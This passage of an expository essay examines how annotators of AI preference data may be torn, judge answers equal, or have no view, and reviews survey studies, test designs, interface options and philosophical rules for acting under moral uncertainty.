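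The estimates are also fragile. In simulations with 1,000 respondents and a perfectly specified model, intervals that should have contained the true weights on the spread 95% of the time did so 83% of the time. When Keele and Park replaced one of the variables that determine the spread with a stand-in that had a correlation of 0.9 with the original, coverage fell to 37% for one weight and 8% for the other. A survey measure of someone's moral values probably correlates much less closely with the values themselves. With answers on a four-point scale, coverage was 95% or more when every variable was right, but not reliably when one was wrong. This gives developers a modest reason to keep annotators' ratings of how strong their preferences are.

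Alvarez and Brehm examined four questions on racial policy, along with core beliefs such as individualism and authoritarianism, and concluded that people's answers varied because of uncertainty rather than ambivalence. So their approach doesn't find inner conflict in every heated topic. Their later book, *Hard Choices, Easy Answers* (2002), classes opinions on abortion and euthanasia as ambivalent but finds that Americans are most often uncertain, meaning that they know what they value but not how to apply it to a political choice.

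Alvarez and Brehm's "uncertainty" is closer to factual than to moral uncertainty, so it doesn't quite describe a torn annotator, who may know every relevant fact and still be unsure. He isn't quite ambivalent in their sense either, because a good moral argument could change his mind.

A researcher could adapt the method by giving a random half of the annotators more background, for example on how dying people usually react to such news. This would be better than comparing informed with uninformed people, who differ in many other ways. The prediction is less clear-cut than the theory suggests, because a fact can settle a conflict of values in a particular case. If the torn annotator learns that the relative has asked for the truth, he may choose A at once. The added facts should therefore help people understand the situation without obviously favoring either side.

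### Making one answer slightly better

The small-improvement argument also suggests an experiment. Annotators first compare A with B. On later occasions, they compare A+, an improved version of A, with A and with B. The improvement could be replacing a clumsy sentence with a clearer one of the same length, so that a habit of choosing longer answers doesn't affect the result.

Suppose annotators choose A over B half the time, and choose A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A 95% of the time. If they judge A and B equal, they should also choose A+ over B about 95% of the time. If they are instead torn between A and B, the improvement should barely change their choices. For example, if the balance of an annotator's moral reasons varies evenly between 10 points for B and 10 points for A, and the improvement is worth 1 point, the chance of choosing A+ over B is only 55%.

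An annotator with no view might behave like someone who judges the answers equal. She has no moral reason to favor either answer, so she may choose A+ over B for its better sentence. If she instead always clicks on the left answer, she will choose A+ over B half the time, as if she were torn. The comparison between A+ and A can detect this, because she will also choose A+ over A only half the time.

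The torn annotator, unable to settle the moral question, could also reasonably pick the better-written answer. His choices would then match those of someone who judged the originals equal. Asking him how much better he thinks A+ is than B, and whether he still has doubts, would help distinguish the two. Messerli and Reuter's study suggests that people outside philosophy can understand such comparisons.

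### Looking for a principle behind several choices

A researcher can learn little about an annotator's values from one forced choice about the dying relative, but a good deal from twenty choices between honesty and kindness. The cases might range from a friend asking about a dull haircut to a patient asking about a fatal diagnosis, with the truth hurting more in each successive case. An annotator who feels both pulls should favor honesty when the truth hurts little and shift toward kindness as it hurts more. An annotator who has no view on any of these questions should favor honesty equally often throughout, provided the researcher has balanced the position and length of the answers.

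This test checks whether reasons influence an annotator's answers, so wavering on close cases doesn't count against them. It would suit people like the 55 kidney-study participants who often changed their answers but kept weighing the patients' features in much the same way. It would also identify someone who has never considered the case of the dying relative but has principles that apply to it.

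The annotator who judges telling and silence equal should show the same pattern as the torn one. He presumably reached his verdict by weighing how much the truth matters against how much it hurts, so in milder cases he would favor honesty. A flat pattern is also ambiguous, because it could come from someone who cares about a principle the researcher didn't think of, such as whether the person asked.

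### Offering an argument

An argument should sway an annotator with no view much more than one who has long weighed the question and remains torn. Suppose the torn annotator has ten considerations on each side and follows whichever comes to mind. One more argument for A raises his chance of choosing A from 50% to about 52%. If an annotator with no view hears the same argument, it is her only consideration, so she may choose A every time.

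To distinguish inner conflict from the absence of a view, a researcher could show a random half of the annotators a familiar argument for telling and the other half a familiar argument for silence. In a simple model, the two halves would differ by about 5 percentage points if the annotators were torn, and by up to 100 if they had no view. An annotator who judges the two answers equal should hardly react, because he has already considered the familiar arguments. A new argument could affect him strongly, because any reason he accepts would break the tie, as would a small improvement to one answer.

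People may follow an argument because they take it as a hint about what the company wants. To check for this, a third group could read a sentence that takes a side without giving a reason, such as "Some people think the relative should know". If this sentence sways people as much as the argument does, the researcher has measured obedience. The test also creates views in people who had none, so its results don't belong in the training data.

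### Timing the choice

Response time is the easiest measurement to collect, because an interface can record it without extra questions. In the experiments by Schneider and colleagues, students took about 1.5 seconds to judge conflicted items and 1.25 seconds to judge one-sided ones. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues also took longer when they went against their usual choice.

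Slow answers have several causes. Schneider and colleagues found no clear relationship between response time and pull, and conflicted items took longer even after they adjusted for pull. They suggest people may also be considering more aspects of the topic or holding back a response.

The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, shows why decision time alone can't identify an annotator who has no view. In this model, evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches a limit for either answer. If the evidence drifts toward A at rate v and both limits lie at distance a from the starting point, the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av) when the noise has a standard size. With no drift, the average is a².

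A convinced annotator with a drift of 3 and a limit of 1 chooses A more than 99% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. An annotator with no drift and the same limit takes 1 unit on average, whether they are torn or have no view. But if the annotator with no view settles for half as much evidence, their limit is 0.5 and they take only 0.25 units, less than the convinced annotator. Fast answers can therefore come from conviction or from a lack of interest in the question, and slow ones can come from conflict or from an honest attempt to construct a preference.

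Annotators who feel torn can also answer quickly. According to Schneider and Schwarz, when a decision matters little to people personally, they may resolve a conflict by attending to only one side of it. Annotators paid to answer questions about a stranger's family could easily do this. Reading time also makes the conflict harder to detect, because a difference of a quarter of a second disappears in a task that takes a minute. Researchers would have to compare each annotator's time with that person's usual time on texts of similar length, or have annotators read first and time only the final click.

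### What each test predicts

None of these experiments has tested the full set of predictions on AI annotators. The nearest attempt is the analysis of harm ratings by Ghafouri and colleagues, which had no independent measure of who was torn and who had no view. Studies of students or survey participants support the predictions about separate ratings, mouse paths and the effect of information. The predictions about small improvements and familiar arguments rest mostly on reasoning about what each state involves.

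No single test separates annotators who are torn, those who judge the two answers equal, and those who have no view, but some pairs of tests might. A developer could ask annotators to rate the reasons for each answer, then slightly improve one answer and check whether their preferences change. Low ratings for both sides would suggest that an annotator has no view. Among annotators who rate both sides highly, the improvement should sway those who judge the answers equal much more than those who are torn. The developer could try this pair of tests on a few hundred moral comparisons before deciding whether to use it more widely.

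| Test | Torn | No view | Judged equal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the reasons on each side | Both high | Both low | Equal, at any level | Students and survey participants |
| Track the mouse | Path bends toward the rejected answer | Less bend, if the case resembles a neutral item | Unclear | Students and other participants, on single items |
| Give more facts | Little change, unless a fact settles the case | More predictable, if she has principles to apply | Little change, unless a fact breaks the tie | US survey respondents, with disputed statistics |
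| Improve one answer slightly | Little change, unless he uses it to break the tie | Improved answer wins, if she notices | Improved answer wins | People outside philosophy, not annotators |
| Vary the strength of a shared principle | Choices follow its strength | No pattern, if she has no relevant principles | Choices follow its strength | Partial evidence from kidney choices |
| Offer a familiar argument | Small shift | Large shift | Almost no shift | No direct test on annotators |
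| Time the choice | Usually slow | Fast with a shortcut, slow if she constructs a preference | Fast if he has already decided | Students and kidney-study participants |

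## Letting annotators say that they cannot choose

Most of these tests need extra questions or a second round of comparisons. Adding answers such as "equally good" and "no view" to the comparison itself takes less work, and lets annotators report indifference or uncertainty when they choose. Whether this works depends on why people choose these answers and what they would have chosen without them. The best evidence comes from surveys about kidney patients and public policy, not from people who annotate AI responses.

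### What would-be coin flippers choose

The kidney survey in which McElfresh and colleagues let only one of two groups ask for a coin flip was the first of two studies. In each pair of patients, the same one was more popular in both groups. The votes add up as follows:

| Group | For the more popular patient | For the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could ask for a coin flip (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
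| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |

Dropping the coin flips exaggerates the majority, giving the more popular patients 89% of the votes, compared with 83% among the people who had to choose. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient understates the majority. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods in statistical tests.

The same totals give the estimate that about 71% of would-be coin flippers side with the majority when forced to choose. The more popular patients received 62.5% of all answers in the first group and 83.4% in the second. If the groups are otherwise alike, and people who chose a patient when they could have flipped a coin would have chosen the same one without that option, the extra 21 percentage points must come from the 29.6% of answers that were coin flips. Dividing 21 by 29.6 gives 71%. The margin of error is at least 13 points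 either way, but even 58% would mean that these forced labels aren't pure noise.

The lean among would-be coin flippers varies a good deal from pair to pair. On one pair, 35 of the 62 people asked for a coin flip, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. The calculation above implies that nearly all the would-be coin flippers leaned the same way. On another pair, 26 people asked for a coin flip and the people who had to choose split 38 to 22, which implies that only about a third of the would-be coin flippers leaned toward the majority's choice. With so few people, the estimates for single pairs are rough.

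A consistent forced choice can misrepresent what people think. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. Many presumably notice the difference and think it too small to decide who lives. A reward model trained on the forced choices would learn a strong preference against the heavier drinker. For example, a vote of 54 to 6 produces a score gap of ln(54/6), or 2.2, even if most voters would have preferred to flip a coin.

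A coin flip in the kidney case also gives both patients an equal chance, so someone who asks for one may have a firm view about fairness and no doubts. An annotator who declines to choose between two pieces of advice doesn't give anyone a fair chance.

### Five explanations for indecision

In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why people ask for coin flips. They showed each of 264 people 40 pairs of patients with random ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents. Half the participants could ask for a coin flip, and 26 of those 132 never did. The researchers left these 26 out and fitted five models of indecision to each remaining person's answers.

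All five models give each patient a value based on the three features. They also give each response a score, and the chance of a response is proportional to e raised to its score. In the simplest model, the score for choosing A is A's value minus B's, the score for choosing B is the reverse, and the score for a coin flip is a constant. If the constant is 1, someone who values the patients equally asks for a coin flip 58% of the time. If one patient's value is 3 points higher, the rate falls to 12%.

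The other models make the coin flip depend on something else. The table shows how many people each model fitted best, judged on 20 answers that the researchers had held back:

| People prefer a coin flip when | Closest state in an annotator | Could flip (106 people) | Had to choose (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | Judged equality | 29 | 26 |
| The patients are far apart in value | None | 11 | 31 |
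| Neither patient is good enough | None | 8 | 1 |
| Both patients have high value | Inner conflict | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | Incomparability | 0 | 2 |

A small neural network, included for comparison, fitted best for another 30 people in the first group and 61 in the second, but it does not explain why people are undecided. A model of random answers, the nearest thing to a person with no view, fitted best for only one person in the first group and six in the second.

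McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single model suits everyone, and that closeness in value is only one reason for indecision. The result is suggestive, but the models' predictions hardly differed. In the group that could flip a coin, the five models typically gave a person's actual answer a probability between 39% and 44%, compared with 33% for guessing. With only 20 answers per person, many people's best-fitting model must have come out ahead by chance, so people may be more alike than the table suggests.

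We can learn even less about the causes of indecision from the forced choices. The first two models in the table are based on opposite assumptions about when people are undecided, yet both typically gave the forced answers a probability of about 62%. McElfresh and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula did worse, at 58%. The gap may be partly an artifact, because a difference in value counts twice in the scores of those two models and the researchers capped the weights of the features. The two models could therefore produce probabilities further from 50% than the others could. The models based on whether patients are good enough count the difference once, and they fitted the forced choices about as well as the Bradley-Terry formula did.

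### Strong reasons on both sides, or none on either

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, explain indecision by supposing that one person holds several priorities, such as honesty and kindness. Each priority has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. In a given comparison, each priority provides evidence for one answer, for the other, or for neither. Let s_A be the total weighted evidence for A and s_B the total for B. Two thresholds, t and k, then define two ways of being undecided:

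- *Indifference*: s_A + s_B < t
- *Conflict*: s_A + s_B ≥ t, but |s_A − s_B| < k(s_A + s_B)

Flanigan and Si illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Their definitions of conflict and indifference resemble the separate ratings of good and bad that psychologists use, except that the evidence comes from named priorities.

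Suppose the torn annotator gives honesty and kindness a weight of 0.5 each, and both thresholds are 0.25. Honesty favors telling the dying relative with a strength of 0.9, so s_A is 0.45. Kindness favors silence with a strength of 0.8, so s_B is 0.40. The total of 0.85 is above the first threshold, but the lead of 0.05 is below the 0.21 needed for a decision, so the annotator is in conflict. Now suppose the truth would hurt the relative only a little, and kindness favored silence with a strength of 0.2. Then s_B would fall to 0.10 and the annotator would choose A.

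An annotator who finds two polite greetings equally good has a view, but Flanigan and Si count her as indifferent because nothing she cares about separates the greetings. They count an annotator as conflicted, not indifferent, if he weighs strong reasons for telling and for staying silent and judges the two options equal, even though he has reached a verdict and feels no doubt.

The formula fits the annotator with no view even less well. If she has no principles that bear on deathbed honesty, it classes her as indifferent, but she wouldn't claim that nothing important is at stake. If she has relevant principles but has never applied them, the formula has no state for this, so it treats them as already applied and may class her as conflicted or even assign her a firm choice.

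The weights also leave out moral uncertainty, because they describe how much each priority matters to a person but not how confident the person is that it should matter. For example, someone who is sure that honesty and kindness matter equally and someone who suspects that only one of them matters could have the same weights.

### How people describe hard choices

The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* contain examples of several of these states. The researchers asked 20 members of the American public to decide three kidney cases and explain their reasoning. In one case, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. Twelve people chose A.

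A forced choice would produce the same label for two participants who chose A but described very different states of mind. One said that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and picked the patient who had waited longer. The other imagined a child who would have a parent for ten more years, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The first seems to have judged the patients nearly equal and looked for a tiebreaker, while the second sounds torn.

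A third participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose B because of the extra years of life. Several others settled hard cases by relying on one important feature. Another gave the patients points and then struggled when the totals were equal. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. One liked the idea of leaving the decision to a computer to avoid feeling guilty, which is a reason to opt out that is unrelated to how close the options are.

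Flanigan and Si searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, self-correction and going back and forth. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of the three cases. Ordinary comparisons would probably produce less hesitation, because the interviewers had picked cases likely to be difficult and because explaining a decision aloud gives people more occasion to hedge. The interviews show that people can describe their indecision in conversation, though choosing the right label for it from a list may be harder.

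### What forced answers could cost

To estimate the cost of forcing a choice, Flanigan and Si simulated people who weigh five features of candidates for a scarce resource. An algorithm asked each simulated person for forced choices and used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the weights. Whenever simulated people were in conflict or indifferent, they followed one of three rules:

| Rule when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
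|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favors one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the value the algorithm's later choices lost, relative to the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the most value it could lose through one mistake, as a share of the largest such gap. The error in the estimated weights was 14% to 24% of the maximum possible, but it was negligible when people answered as the formula assumes.

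The low average losses count in favor of forced choices. An algorithm can misjudge how much each priority matters and still pick good candidates in most cases, as long as it gets the overall direction right. The worst cases are more worrying if they are the ones where a bad decision does serious harm.

The second rule is close to what some interviewed participants described. When simulated people followed it, the algorithm overestimated the weight of their top priority in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. If the torn annotator always settles his conflicts in favor of honesty, a developer who trusts his labels will conclude that he cares less about kindness than he does.

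### What reports of indecision could add

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report their indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the algorithm needed about 25 questions to bring the error in the weights below 0.05, where the maximum possible error is 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014. With only forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

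Throwing the reports away was worse still, with an error of 0.34. OpenAI did much the same when it dropped the ties from InstructGPT's training data. The missing comparisons are the ones in which the evidence is weak or closely balanced, rather than a random sample, so an algorithm that never uses them produces distorted estimates of the weights.

A report of indecision can be very informative. Suppose a person cares only about honesty and kindness, with weights that sum to 1, and compares two answers without error. One answer is more honest, the other is kinder, and they differ as much as possible on both values. If she must choose, picking the honest answer shows only that her weight on honesty is above 0.5. But if she can report conflict, and does so whenever one side leads by less than 20% of the total evidence, a report of conflict shows that the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6.

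The algorithm did almost as well when people could report only general indecision, which covered both conflict and indifference. But separate answers may still be useful with real annotators. The simulation measured only how well the algorithm learned people's weights, and those weights can be used to predict which kind of indecision a comparison would cause. Every simulated person had a complete set of weights, while a real annotator with no view may have none that bear on the question. A general "can't choose" button would mix her answers with those of people who are torn.

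The savings also depend on favorable conditions. The simulated people reported their states accurately apart from some random error, and the algorithm picked the most informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option because it spares them the effort of deciding, and that the gains could be smaller if questions were chosen at random. When the thresholds were so high that most comparisons left the simulated people undecided, the idealized forced choices worked better.

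### The dispute over "no opinion" answers

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" or "don't know" option. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002) made an influential case against it. Krosnick and colleagues analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys and found that the option appealed most to people with the lowest cognitive skills, as measured by education. They argued that it encourages people to avoid the effort of forming or reporting an opinion. The option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest, and many survey organizations stopped offering it.

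Annotators who earn a fixed amount per comparison have a further reason to take this shortcut, since "no view" may be the quickest answer. Some who could have given a considered answer would then choose it, including some who are torn and would rather not keep thinking.

Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), tested a "don't know" option in an online survey of 4,810 Americans. All participants could skip any of eight questions on political issues, and a random half also saw that option. That half answered "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time. The other half skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Annotators are therefore unlikely to skip questions just because they are allowed to, so an interface needs to list "no view" among the answers.

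How often people used the option depended on the topic. Almost 39% used it on a question about the federal estate tax, compared with 6% to 13% on issues such as abortion and the minimum wage. People who knew little about politics used it about twice as often as those who knew a lot. Those who gave an opinion despite having the option were also somewhat surer of their answers, as one would expect if some of the people who chose "don't know" had no view. But the same pattern would appear if people with weak opinions chose "don't know" to save effort.

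If people who were forced to answer often guessed, removing the "don't know" option should push the results toward an even split. Across all eight issues, the average shift was only 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Larger shifts appeared among the least informed respondents. When they could say "don't know", 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax. Without that option, they split almost evenly.

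Random guessing can't easily explain all of this shift. If half of these people had no view and guessed when they had to answer, support for the tax would have risen from 39% to only about 45%. The margin of error is about 8 points, so sampling error may explain the rest. People who would have said "don't know" may also have leaned toward keeping the tax, much as the would-be coin flippers leaned toward one patient. On three of the other issues, the opinions of the least informed did not shift in the expected direction.

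Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both sides of the dispute are partly right. On familiar issues, a "don't know" option mostly loses answers from people who have opinions or can easily form them. On obscure issues, it also removes guesses. Many moral comparisons probably fall between familiar and obscure. Most annotators know what they think of lying in general, but may never have considered whether an AI system should advise someone to hide a family secret from a dying parent.

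### When the people who abstain are different

An opt-out can also bias the results if people on one side use it more. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that a "don't know" option lets people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on issues such as racial integration. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a policy and 40 oppose it, but half the opponents say "don't know" because they're embarrassed. Recorded support is then 60 out of 80, or 75%. Adding more participants wouldn't correct the error, because the missing people all oppose the policy.

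Annotators may have similar reasons to hide an opinion. An annotator who thinks a comforting lie is best for the dying relative may suspect the AI company wants honesty, and choose "no view" to be safe. A developer who discards those answers will overestimate annotators' support for telling the truth.

Removing the "no view" option may not solve the problem. If the 20 embarrassed opponents had to answer, they might claim to support the policy, and recorded support would rise to 80%. With the option, the developer can at least see how many opinions are missing. Comparing how often different groups of annotators use it may suggest who is withholding their opinions.

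AI researchers have already used annotators' judgments about unclear cases to filter moral data. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios for testing language models. For the scenarios meant to be easy, three annotators judged whether one of two actions was clearly preferable, and the researchers removed the scenarios that a majority found ambiguous, leaving 687. A majority vote can miss a good deal of hesitation. If 30% of annotators would find a scenario ambiguous, at least two out of three will do so only about 22% of the time, so the scenario will usually be kept as a clear case. For the 680 scenarios meant to be hard, the researchers relied on their own design and review to ensure that neither action was clearly preferable. They didn't ask annotators whether they were torn, had no view or judged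 the actions equal.

### Wording for separate answers

To separate these states, an interface could add three answers to the usual choice between A and B. For the dying relative, the question might read: "Apart from how well they're written, which answer gives better advice about whether to tell?" The options would be:

- A gives better advice.
- B gives better advice.
- I'm torn. I see strong reasons on both sides and can't settle which advice is better.
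- They're equally good. I've compared the advice and think that neither is better.
- I have no view. I haven't formed an opinion on this question.

The interface could then ask people who chose one of the last three answers which piece of advice they would pick if they had to. People who chose A or B could answer a question of similar length, such as how sure they are, so that opting out saves no time. The instructions could say that "no view" is a useful answer and doesn't affect pay. Otherwise, people may choose "equally good" because it sounds more thoughtful than admitting they have no opinion.

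An annotator who finds the answers incomparable will probably choose "I'm torn", because that option comes closest. A follow-up question could separate her from someone who is morally uncertain: "Do you think one of them is better, even though you can't tell which?" The uncertain annotator may well say yes, while the one who finds the answers incomparable should say no. None of the options may fit annotators who need more facts or who think a stranger shouldn't decide, so the form should include a space for comments.

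None of the studies above offered "torn", "equally good" and "no view" together, so it's unclear whether annotators would choose the one that applies to them. Researchers could check this by comparing annotators' answers with separate ratings of the reasons for telling and for staying silent.

The follow-up choice also helps check whether annotators who report no view really have none. Once the researchers have balanced the position and length of the two answers, people with no view should split about evenly. If those who reported no view lean strongly toward one side, many of them have an opinion after all, or are responding to something else in the text. A hundred such people would give an estimate of the split to within about 10 percentage points. Comparing separate groups, as McElfresh and colleagues did, would be far less precise when few people report no view. If 10% of annotators did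 so, even two groups of 1,000 would leave a margin of error of up to 44 points. However, people who have just said they have no view may choose differently in the follow-up from people who never had that option.

It is also unclear how annotators would use the options over time. The survey participants answered at most a few dozen questions, but an annotator may compare hundreds of answers and gradually learn which option takes the least thought.

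## What theories of moral uncertainty imply for each state

An interface with the right options can show that an annotator is torn, but not how his doubts led him to A or B when he had to choose. Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty, and these rules can require opposite choices from the same person. They all start from how likely the person thinks each moral view is to be true, so they offer little guidance to an annotator who has no view. Whether a developer should count such an annotator's label depends mostly on what the developer wants annotators to contribute.

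### Three rules for the torn annotator

Suppose the torn annotator has 0.6 credence in an honesty view, on which answer A (tell the dying relative) is 10 points better than answer B (stay silent), and 0.4 credence in a kindness view, on which B is 30 points better than A. The points measure *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing an option.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that he should choose the answer with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, the average of its scores on the different views, weighted by his credence in each. If the worse answer scores 0 on each view, A gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B gets 0.4 × 30 = 12, so B wins by 6. People already reason this way about facts when they buy fire insurance for a house that probably won't burn down. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the same reasoning can apply to moral truths even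 if they aren't a matter of chance. The thousandth digit of pi isn't a matter of chance either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, which is to follow the moral theory one finds most credible. Under this rule, the annotator chooses A because he finds the honesty view more credible, and the 30 points at stake on the kindness view make no difference.

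*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) models a person's moral uncertainty as a parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, so the honesty view gets 60 seats out of 100 and the kindness view gets 40. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. No lottery is actually held, and the option with the most votes wins.

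With only A and B available, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, and A wins by 60 to 40. Suppose they can also choose answer C, which advises telling only if the relative asks. C scores 7 on the honesty view and 25 on the kindness view. In a lottery between A and B, the honesty delegates could expect 6 points by their own measure and the kindness delegates 12 by theirs. Both groups do better with C, so they agree on it. C also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 14.2, although it isn't the best answer on either view.

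| Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | B | C |
| My Favourite Theory | A | A |
| Moral parliament | A | C |

Delegates in a moral parliament can also trade votes across decisions. The delegates for kindness might give way on a question about a dull haircut in exchange for silence at the deathbed. The annotator's label on one comparison would then depend on which others he considered with it. But deciding each question separately can produce cyclical preferences. If a person divides his credence evenly among three views, his parliament may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one.

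### Objections to following a favorite theory

MacAskill and colleagues object that My Favourite Theory depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the annotator learns that his honesty view comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The kindness view is now his favorite at 0.4, so he has to switch to B, although both honesty versions still favor A. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two versions as one theory if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. Hardly anyone could be certain of that, so most people's credence would still be split among a great many theories.

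Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, now rejects the rule for another reason. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise his credence in one of them to 0.6. He must then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory he has come to favor and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory always selects the risky option. Whichever theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, so the expected value of following the rule is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option would give 4. He therefore knows before hearing the argument that, on both theories, the rule does worse in expectation than always choosing the safe option.

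### What the label leaves out

Two annotators who reflect equally carefully, have the same credences and agree about the stakes can still give opposite labels if one maximizes expected choiceworthiness and the other follows the theory he finds most credible. If half of a group used each rule, the group would look firmly divided over honesty and kindness, even in repeated comparisons, although its members would differ only about how to act on the same doubts.

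An annotator can even choose the answer he thinks is probably worse. Suppose he is 90% sure of the honesty view, with 10 points at stake, and gives the remaining 10% to a kindness view with 100 points at stake. Expected choiceworthiness favors B by 10 to 9. A developer would naturally read a label for B as a sign that the annotator thinks silence is the better advice, although he is 90% sure that it isn't. To learn what he thinks, the developer would have to ask him how likely each answer is to be the better advice and how serious a mistake would be in either direction.

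### Comparing the stakes

The worked example assumes that 10 points on the honesty view and 30 on the kindness view belong to one scale, but moral theories don't usually come with a way to convert between their scales. Halving every number in the kindness view would preserve all its rankings but turn the annotator's choice of B into a tie.

Natural-looking exchange rates between moral theories can have absurd results. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. The policy is an improvement under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's happiness, but not under average utilitarianism. If one unit of total happiness counts as much as one unit of average happiness, a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% sure of average utilitarianism.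 Hedden concludes that the search for a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty is doomed.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. Two forms of utilitarianism may agree about humans and differ only on whether animals count, in which case the value of a human life gives them a common unit. If two theories have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling them so that their scores for the options have the same variance. Gustafsson objects that even a universal scale would leave an arbitrary choice. Any theory could have a twin that ranks everything identically but doubles all the stakes, and the arguments for the theory would support its twin equally well. Gustafsson grants, however, that maximizing expected value may still be the best approach, because anyone who keeps to one exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, avoids the flaw in My Favourite Theory.

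Annotators may often face the easy kind of comparison, because they seldom choose between complete theories. The torn annotator might think a week of distress is equally bad on both of his views and be unsure only how much concealing the truth matters in comparison. A developer who collected ratings of the stakes from many people would have a harder problem, because two people who consider the stakes equally high may rate them 30 and 10.

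### When an extreme view takes over

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can also let a view with a tiny credence determine the choice, a problem known as *fanaticism*. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which a certain lie would do a lot of good, and 1% sure of a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. One percent of infinity is still infinite, so he must not lie. An annotator with the same 1% doubt would have to reject every answer that recommends a lie.

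The book's main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since a small chance of an infinitely good heaven would outweigh every ordinary consideration. Whatever solves the problem for facts should solve it for morality too. This is a reasonable defense of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory solution for either.

A theory with very low credence can decide a choice even when the stakes are finite. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 0.01 in a theory of strict duties, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right,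 so the robot enters the right room even though the utilitarian theory favors the left.

Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by their weighted median score instead of their average, and prove that this prevents fanaticism. But with only two theories, the weighted median is the score on whichever theory has more than half the credence. In the worked example it selects A, as My Favourite Theory does, and the higher stakes on the kindness view again have no effect. The parliamentary approach is a compromise, because attaching enormous stakes to everything doesn't gain a view more seats, but its delegates can use their bargaining power on the decisions that matter most to them. Newberry and Ord admit that inconsistent rankings, such as the cycle among A, B and C, are almost unavoidable if a method is to prevent fanaticism.

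### The view that moral uncertainty changes nothing

Some philosophers deny that people should hedge against their moral doubts. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an unlabeled bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that it is permissible, though she still has some doubt. Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, but Weatherson argues that Martha does nothing wrong by eating a steak. If Martha gave up meat only as a hedge, her motive would be to avoid wrongdoing as such, which Weatherson regards as an unattractive substitute for caring about animals.

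In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) imagines Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, Bob gives 10% credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, maximizing expected moral value would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should obviously teach her, and that she could rightly resent a refusal. If people's moral credences determined what they ought to do, someone certain of a terrible moral view would also be blameless for acting on it, but Harman denies that such certainty is an excuse.

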